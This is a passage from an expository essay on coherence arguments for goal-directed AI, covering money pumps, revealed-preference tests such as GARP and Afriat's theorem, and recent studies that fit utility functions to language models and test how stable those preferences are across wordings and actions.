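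She also doubted that having people carry out the plans would help much. In her view, people who follow a plan they don't understand are just an extension of the machine, and people who do understand it might as well let the machine carry it out. But people who understand a plan can also reject it, and a machine whose model shows that resources are useful won't necessarily acquire them. As Shah pointed out, that depends on how the machine searches for plans and what it does with them.

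### Why Shah expects goal-directed machines

Shah thinks people are likely to build goal-directed systems. His follow-up essay of January 2019, *Will humans build goal-directed agents?*, considers the economic pressure to do so. A business may find it more efficient to use a machine that pursues a result by itself than one that needs instructions at every step. Shah thought Krueger's point that nobody can build an enormous table of random actions belonged with this argument about efficiency.

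He has mentioned other reasons why machines might be goal-directed. People may want goal-directed agents, or machines trained on tasks that developers specify may develop a core of general intelligence that makes them goal-directed. He also expects a machine that contains an explicit utility function and maximises it to be goal-directed most of the time, because its designers would have to keep the function fairly simple to write it down.

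When he wrote these essays, he doubted that deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by reward, would lead to general intelligence. He later thought it had a better chance, so he expected powerful systems to be more goal-directed, though he still thought it was unclear whether the method leads to goal-directed systems.

About a year after his first essay, Shah wrote that the essay limits which arguments people can use for the danger of AI but doesn't show that their conclusion is wrong. He thought someone who was 99% confident of that conclusion purely because of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem should become less confident. He doubted that many people had reasoned that way, so he didn't expect his point to change most people's estimates of the danger much.

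### How strongly selection favours results

Everyone in these exchanges can now accept that the theorem alone doesn't imply that a machine will have preferences about outcomes, but they still disagree about how reliably training produces such preferences.

Grace points out that hundreds of thousands of years of evolution and culture haven't made people coherent, since people still make Allais's choices. As she acknowledges, this is weak evidence about machines. Engineers have quickly built computers that do things evolution took far longer to achieve, and hypocrisy and other kinds of apparent incoherence may have helped our ancestors deal with each other.

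One of her readers suggested that the pressure depends on how often an agent encounters money pumps. If it encounters only one, it can make a small fix for that case and keep its other preferences. With 100 goods, there are 161,700 groups of three. If the agent's preference within each pair is random, an average of a quarter of these groups form cycles, which gives about 40,000 simple money pumps. An agent that encounters only one of them has little reason to rank all 100 goods.

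Byrnes imagined a class of teenagers running a pretend stock market. They don't care about ending up with lots of fake money but want the share prices to show their favourite silly numbers, so they leave open many chances for an easy profit. A reader replied that students who trade like this will soon run out of money, and that those who trade coherently, even by accident, will then dominate the market. That seems right if the game lasts long enough and players can't get more money. But selection only reduces the broke students' influence on prices and doesn't make them care about profit.

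One sceptic doubted that training a language model to be capable makes it coherent, but imagined how Yudkowsky might reply. Perhaps neither a language model nor a human brain becomes coherent, but a larger process that uses one to achieve some goal does. A company, for example, can pursue profit more consistently than any of its employees. If this is right, we should look for coherence in the whole system of models, tools and instructions. Examining one model might mislead us, because it could be more or less coherent than the system.

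### Whether coherence adds anything

If we assume that training produces machines that care about results, we have already assumed goal-directed behaviour. We can still use coherence arguments to identify waste when we don't know how much such a machine values each result.

Imagine a machine that works 30 hours a week on mathematics and programming problems, with plenty of both available. It cares only about how many of each it solves. In the first week, a mathematics problem takes 2 hours and a programming problem takes 5. In the second week, mathematics takes 3 hours and programming still takes 5. Compare two plans:

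| Plan | Mathematics problems solved | Programming problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Programming first, then mathematics | 10 | 6 |
| Mathematics first, then programming | 15 | 6 |

If the machine puts any positive value on mathematics problems, the second plan is better, whatever value it puts on programming problems. Trainers who reward solving both kinds will therefore favour the second plan, however they weigh the two. We can't infer this from the machine "caring about solving problems" unless we also assume that it avoids waste. But if the machine cared about the order in which it solved the problems, the first plan might be better.

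Shah makes the same point in general terms, saying that coherence arguments need a further assumption, for example that the agent values some resource only for what it can do with it. A critic answered that coherence is sometimes enough, depending on what the agent is coherent about. The two soon agreed that they were probably arguing about the word "assumption", since choosing what the agent is coherent about already restricts its preferences.

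Daniel Filan, a colleague of Shah's, thought that a coherence argument could include the observation that nobody would agree to give away unlimited money for nothing, which suggests some goals. Shah replied that no theorem forbids giving it away, and that someone might give their money to a person who shares their aims and would spend it better, or whose happiness they value. Filan explained that he meant theorems that take the refusal to give money away as an axiom and derive something interesting from it.

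Caring about results doesn't guarantee full coherence either. Thornley's agent in *There are no coherence theorems* may care deeply about both the Fabergé egg and the wedding album and still have no preference between them. Thornley's policy for protecting the agent from loss assumes that the agent knows what trades are coming. One critic compared this to saying that you can always win at chess if you know your opponent's moves. Real agents don't know what offers they will get, and the critic expects them to become harder to exploit as their preferences become more explicit and coherent. Whether training closes the remaining gaps in a machine's preferences would then depend on how much the machine loses because of them when it can't foresee its choices.

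## Tests that an expected utility claim can fail

An experiment could help show whether training leaves gaps or conflicts in a machine's preferences, as long as the experimenter decides what counts as an outcome before seeing the machine's choices. If the same outcome then appears in several choices, one choice can conflict with another. Economists have long tested people this way, and researchers have recently begun to test language models too.

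### Three kinds of evidence

If outcomes are whole histories, neither a single run nor a whole policy can count against the claim that an agent maximises expected utility, because the policy-matching utility function fits both. The choices the agent would make among lotteries can count against it, because they may violate transitivity or independence.

If the only outcome is whether the twitching robot breaks the vase beside it, a whole policy is enough.

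| What we know | Outcomes are whole histories | The outcome is whether the vase breaks |
|---|---|---|
| One run | Rules out nothing | Rules out nothing |
| The whole policy | Rules out nothing | Rules out 112 of 128 policies, unless the robot is indifferent |
| Choices among lotteries | Can violate the axioms | Can violate the axioms |

These differences matter for a concession Shah made to a reviewer of his essay. He granted that the claim isn't vacuous if we know a system's counterfactual behaviour, meaning what it would do in circumstances that don't occur. The reviewer thought we can often specify this behaviour in full.

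But what the robot would have done if the light had gone off can't test the claim, because it is already part of the robot's policy. We need to know either how the robot would choose among lotteries over histories, including histories in which chance moves its arm, or how it behaves in several situations that can lead to the same outcome. The second option requires us to treat outcomes as the same even when their histories differ.

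A test that uses lotteries must still specify what counts as the same outcome. Choosing a lottery is itself an action, so someone could count "history A after turning down a coin toss" and "history A after accepting one" as different outcomes. That would make any violation consistent with expected utility maximisation, just as counting regret as part of the outcome does for the Allais choices.

The reviewer's example was the bacterium *E. coli*, which has to use limited resources efficiently as it swims in search of food. He expected coherence theorems to yield predictions about it, and thought that failed predictions would teach us something about the bacterium or the selection pressures on it. Shah agreed that for a particular system it is often obvious what counts as a limited resource, and that the theorems then have content. His objection applies when we know nothing about the system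 except that it is intelligent.

### Afriat's theorem

Economists have a well-developed test for shoppers who buy bundles of goods at changing prices. The test treats the bundle as the outcome and requires the same utility function to explain every purchase. These assumptions alone don't rule out any purchases, because a constant utility function fits them all, as Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*. Economists therefore usually also assume that the shopper always prefers more to less.

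If a shopper buys bundle x when bundle y costs no more, economists call x revealed preferred to y. If y costs less, x is strictly revealed preferred to y. Under the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP), if a chain of revealed preferences leads from x to y, then y must not be strictly revealed preferred to x.

Suppose a shopper buys four tins of soup and one bottle of lemonade, written (4, 1), when soup costs 2 pounds a tin and lemonade costs 1 pound a bottle. When soup costs 1 pound and lemonade costs 2 pounds, the shopper buys (1, 4).

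| Prices (soup, lemonade) | Cost of (4, 1) | Cost of (1, 4) | Bundle bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 9 | 6 | (4, 1) |
| (1, 2) | 6 | 9 | (1, 4) |

Each time, the bundle the shopper didn't buy was 3 pounds cheaper, so the shopper could have bought it and had money left for something else. At the first prices, the shopper could have bought (2, 4) for 8 pounds. If the shopper maximises a utility function U and prefers more to less, then U(4, 1) ≥ U(2, 4) > U(1, 4). At the second prices, (4, 2) also costs 8 pounds, so U(1, 4) ≥ U(4, 2) > U(4, 1). No function can satisfy both conditions.

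This argument shows that a maximiser who prefers more to less must satisfy GARP. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved the converse. If a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP, some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function explains all of them. So GARP is the only restriction that maximising such a function places on the purchases.

The proof constructs the function. Let xₜ be the bundle bought on occasion t and pₜ the prices, and write pₜ · x for the cost of bundle x at those prices. If GARP holds, we can find a utility uₜ for each purchase and a positive number λₜ, roughly the value of an extra pound on that occasion, such that for every pair of occasions s and t

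uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ · (xₛ − xₜ)

The utility of any bundle x is then the smallest of the numbers uₜ + λₜ pₜ · (x − xₜ). A bundle that cost no more than xₜ on occasion t has utility at most uₜ, and the inequalities guarantee that xₜ itself has utility exactly uₜ.

For our shopper they require u₂ ≤ u₁ − 3λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 3λ₂. Adding these gives 0 ≤ −3(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible because both λs are positive.

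A shopper who spent the same 9 pounds mainly on whichever drink or soup was cheaper would pass. Suppose they bought (1, 7) at the first prices and (7, 1) at the second. Each time, the other bundle would have cost 15 pounds. Setting both us to 0 and both λs to 1 gives

U(s, l) = min(2s + l, s + 2l) − 9

for s tins of soup and l bottles of lemonade. Both purchases have utility 0, and no bundle that the shopper could have afforded at the time has more.

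### Letting utility depend on the date

Suppose now that the first shopper bought (4, 1) on Monday and (1, 4) on Tuesday, and that utility can depend on the day:

- On Monday, U = s⁸ × l.
- On Tuesday, U = s × l⁸.

More is still better on both days. A shopper maximises a function of this form by dividing their money in proportion to the exponents. On Monday that means spending 8 pounds on soup and 1 on lemonade, which buys (4, 1). On Tuesday it means spending 1 pound on soup and 8 on lemonade, which buys (1, 4). Both purchases now maximise utility, so there is no longer a violation.

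A dated utility function treats "soup on Monday" and "soup on Tuesday" as different outcomes, so it can fit any set of purchases made on different days. It would fit the shopper's purchases whether the weather turned from cold on Monday to hot on Tuesday or stayed the same. A researcher who wants to test the shopper therefore has to assume that the shopper's tastes didn't change between purchases, which is more plausible for purchases a minute apart than for purchases a year apart.

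### A test of 1,182 people

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, used GARP to test how consistently 1,182 adults made choices. The subjects came from an online panel designed to represent Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, a subject saw a line on a graph and chose a position on it, which set how many points went into a blue account and how many into a red one. The computer drew the lines at random, so the rate of exchange between the accounts varied. The computer then picked one of the two accounts with equal probability, and only the points in that account counted. Each subject earned 25 cents a point for one randomly chosen round.

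Choi and colleagues treated the pair of account balances as the outcome. They noted that when utility also depends on another factor, such as time, choices will still satisfy GARP if that factor stays fixed, but may violate GARP if it changes. Subjects who made random slips or used rules of thumb might also violate GARP.

To measure how serious the violations were, Choi and colleagues used Afriat's index, which measures how far all of a subject's budgets must shrink before the violations disappear. A score of 1 means there were none. The soup shopper scores 6/9, or about 0.67, because with a budget of 6 pounds each time instead of 9, the other bundle would no longer have cost less than the budget. They also describe an index that treats violations as money pumps. A trader could buy each of the shopper's bundles at the prices where it costs 6 pounds and sell it to the shopper at the prices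 where it costs 9, making 6 pounds in all.

The Dutch subjects scored 0.881 on average, which means their budgets had to shrink by an average of about 12% to remove the violations. 269 subjects, or 22.8%, had no violations. For the other 77.2%, no increasing utility function over account balances explains all 25 choices. Of these, 265 came close, with scores above 0.95.

These scores mean little until we know how someone choosing at random would do. In 1987 the economist Stephen Bronars proposed checking this with simulated choices. A test with few choices is easy to pass by luck. If the soup shopper had spent 9 pounds each time and picked a random point on each budget line, they would have violated GARP only by buying more than three tins at the first prices and more than three bottles at the second. Each has probability 1/3, so both would happen with probability 1/9, and the shopper would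 pass with probability 8/9.

Choi and colleagues simulated 25,000 subjects who chose at random on each of 25 budget lines, and all of them violated GARP. Their average score was 0.659, and only about 5% scored above 0.925, compared with more than half of the real subjects. If the outcomes had been whole histories, all 25,000 would have passed.

A consistency score one standard deviation higher for the person who managed a household's finances was also associated with 15–19% more household wealth, after allowing for income, education and other characteristics. This suggests that the test measures some real ability, though the correlation doesn't show that consistency makes people richer.

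Choi and colleagues also ran a stricter test that treated the two accounts as interchangeable. Both were equally likely to pay, so 20 points in blue and 60 in red is the same gamble as 60 in blue and 20 in red. A person who cares only about money and its chances should value the two gambles equally. When the researchers added a copy of each choice to the data with the accounts swapped, the average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733.

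### From utility to expected utility

GARP tests whether some utility function over pairs of balances fits the choices, but the function need not be an expected utility. Someone who put every point in the blue account would score 1, because a function that counts only blue points fits perfectly. But suppose one of the lines ran from 50 blue points to 100 red points. Putting everything in blue gives an even chance of 50 points or nothing, while putting everything in red would give an even chance of 100 or nothing. Someone who maximised expected utility using the stated odds, and preferred more money to less, would not put everything in blue.

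In *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, Echenique, Imai and Saito (2018) measured this gap by how far a person's beliefs would have to depart from the true odds for their choices to maximise expected utility, assuming that the person isn't risk-seeking. The person who chose all blue on that line would have to think blue at least twice as likely as red. If beliefs could depart from the odds without limit, and differ from one choice to the next, any set of choices would fit, so the test has to include a limit on beliefs.

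They applied the measure to the Dutch data and to two other experiments, each with over 1,000 subjects. Many subjects' choices fitted utility maximisation but not expected utility maximisation. Some people with high scores on Afriat's index were close to expected utility maximisation, and others were far from it. So a high score is good evidence of consistent preferences over balances, but poor evidence that a person weighs outcomes by probability as expected utility theory requires.

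### Testing language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for utility functions in 23 language models, 18 open-source and five proprietary. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed each model two descriptions at a time, asked which state it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B".

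"Utility Engineering" repeated each question and swapped the order of the options to estimate how often a model preferred one outcome to another. A model that always answered "A" would therefore come out as preferring each option half of the time. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, so the paper sampled the most informative ones.

To these answers they fitted a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², and treats each comparison as a random draw from both outcomes' distributions. The probability of choosing x over y is then

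P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x is ahead by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The fit uses two numbers per outcome, or 1,000 in all, so it can't reproduce an arbitrary pattern of answers to all the pairs.

Mazeika and colleagues found that a utility function predicted the answers of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, also had more definite preferences and fewer cycles. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected from random preferences.

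They also asked about lotteries, such as a 50% chance of 100 dollars and a 50% chance of nothing. They fitted a utility to each lottery from the model's choices and compared it with the probability-weighted average utility of the prizes. The two were closer in more capable models, including when a model had to work out the probabilities itself, for example when the lottery was a Democrat winning the next US presidential election and the prizes were wins by particular candidates.

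That is evidence for something closer to expected utility than a ranking of sentences, but only if choice frequencies reflect utilities. The fitted utilities come from how often a model chooses one outcome over another, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms don't connect frequency with utility. An agent that always chose 100 dollars over the lottery, and the lottery over nothing, could obey the axioms, but its choice frequencies wouldn't show whether the lottery's utility was halfway between the other two.

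The models also answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This suggests that the utilities predict answers in another format, but the test didn't measure whether the models would act on those answers.

### Sensitivity to wording

In the best-known result from *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues inferred from the fitted utilities of GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They acknowledged that the model might deny preferring one country's people if asked outright.

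*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested how much this depended on forcing the model to choose. GPT-4o again ranked countries on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but when it could choose a neutral answer, it consistently valued lives equally regardless of nationality. The forced answers may therefore show how the model breaks ties. Utility theory allows an indifferent agent to break ties in any way, so these answers are weak evidence that the model would give up ten lives to save one.

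Mazeika later said in an online discussion that letting models reason before they answered brought the exchange rates much closer to 1. A critic there doubted that a model had one utility function across differently worded questions. Mazeika's side conceded that the models don't have a single utility function, but argued that some rewordings describe different states of the world, so the utilities shouldn't be exactly the same. That can be a fair point, since saying that people would otherwise die does add information. But if every change of wording creates a new outcome, a model's answers can't conflict, just as the shopper's purchases couldn't conflict once soup on Monday and soup on Tuesday counted as different goods.

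We can keep an expected utility claim testable by deciding in advance which changes shouldn't affect an agent's preferences. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that the coherence Mazeika and colleagues found persisted across translation into seven languages, changes in capitalisation and phrasing, and the addition of unrelated text. But it also argues that a model's preferences change with the context in which it is deployed. If so, a utility function fitted in one setting may not describe the model in another.

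*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) reports strong reversals between differently worded prompts in several families of models, including Claude, Llama, Mistral and Qwen, while DeepSeek's models were comparatively stable. So language models need not be unstable in this way, and a result for one family may not hold for another.

*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) repeated an earlier study of moral dilemmas, in which pulling a lever or pushing someone off a footbridge saves more people than it kills. It then tried four versions of the prompt, 100 times for each combination of model and dilemma, and found effects of 69 to 100 percentage points. One version asked whether pulling the lever is morally permissible instead of "Should I pull the lever?" A model could answer those two questions differently without being inconsistent, since an act can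 be permissible without being required. But an experimenter who uses only one version and treats the answer as the model's general moral preference could be badly wrong, and the paper warns that no version gives privileged access to that preference.

### From answers to actions

Even stable answers may not predict what a model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) first repeated the utility fitting for 28 combinations of model and type of outcome. In every case, the fitted function predicted more than 85% of the model's choices on pairs of outcomes that weren't used to fit it. This supports the finding that a utility function can summarise a model's stated preferences well.

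The paper then tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they rated highly. Each model was given the same task twice and told that its work would be entered in a competition. One prompt said that if the entry won, the sponsor would fund an outcome from the top third of the model's ranking. The other promised an outcome from the bottom third. Judges compared the results across 8,400 pairs of prompts and found that the models did not do better work for the outcomes they preferred.

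If an agent wanted the sponsor to fund its favourite outcome, believed the offer and could do better work by trying harder, it should have produced better entries when that outcome was at stake. The result is evidence that at least one of these assumptions is false for the models. They may already have been doing their best, or they may have treated the sponsor as fictional.

*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) studied models' choices between real tasks to avoid relying on what models report. It criticises an earlier experiment for calling preferences "revealed" when the model faced only a hypothetical case and could not plausibly have thought its choice was real. It also cites a 2026 study by Yamin and colleagues that found only moderate coherence between models' revealed and stated preferences. Highly coherent answers about 500 sentences are therefore not enough to predict that a model will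 choose its tasks consistently.
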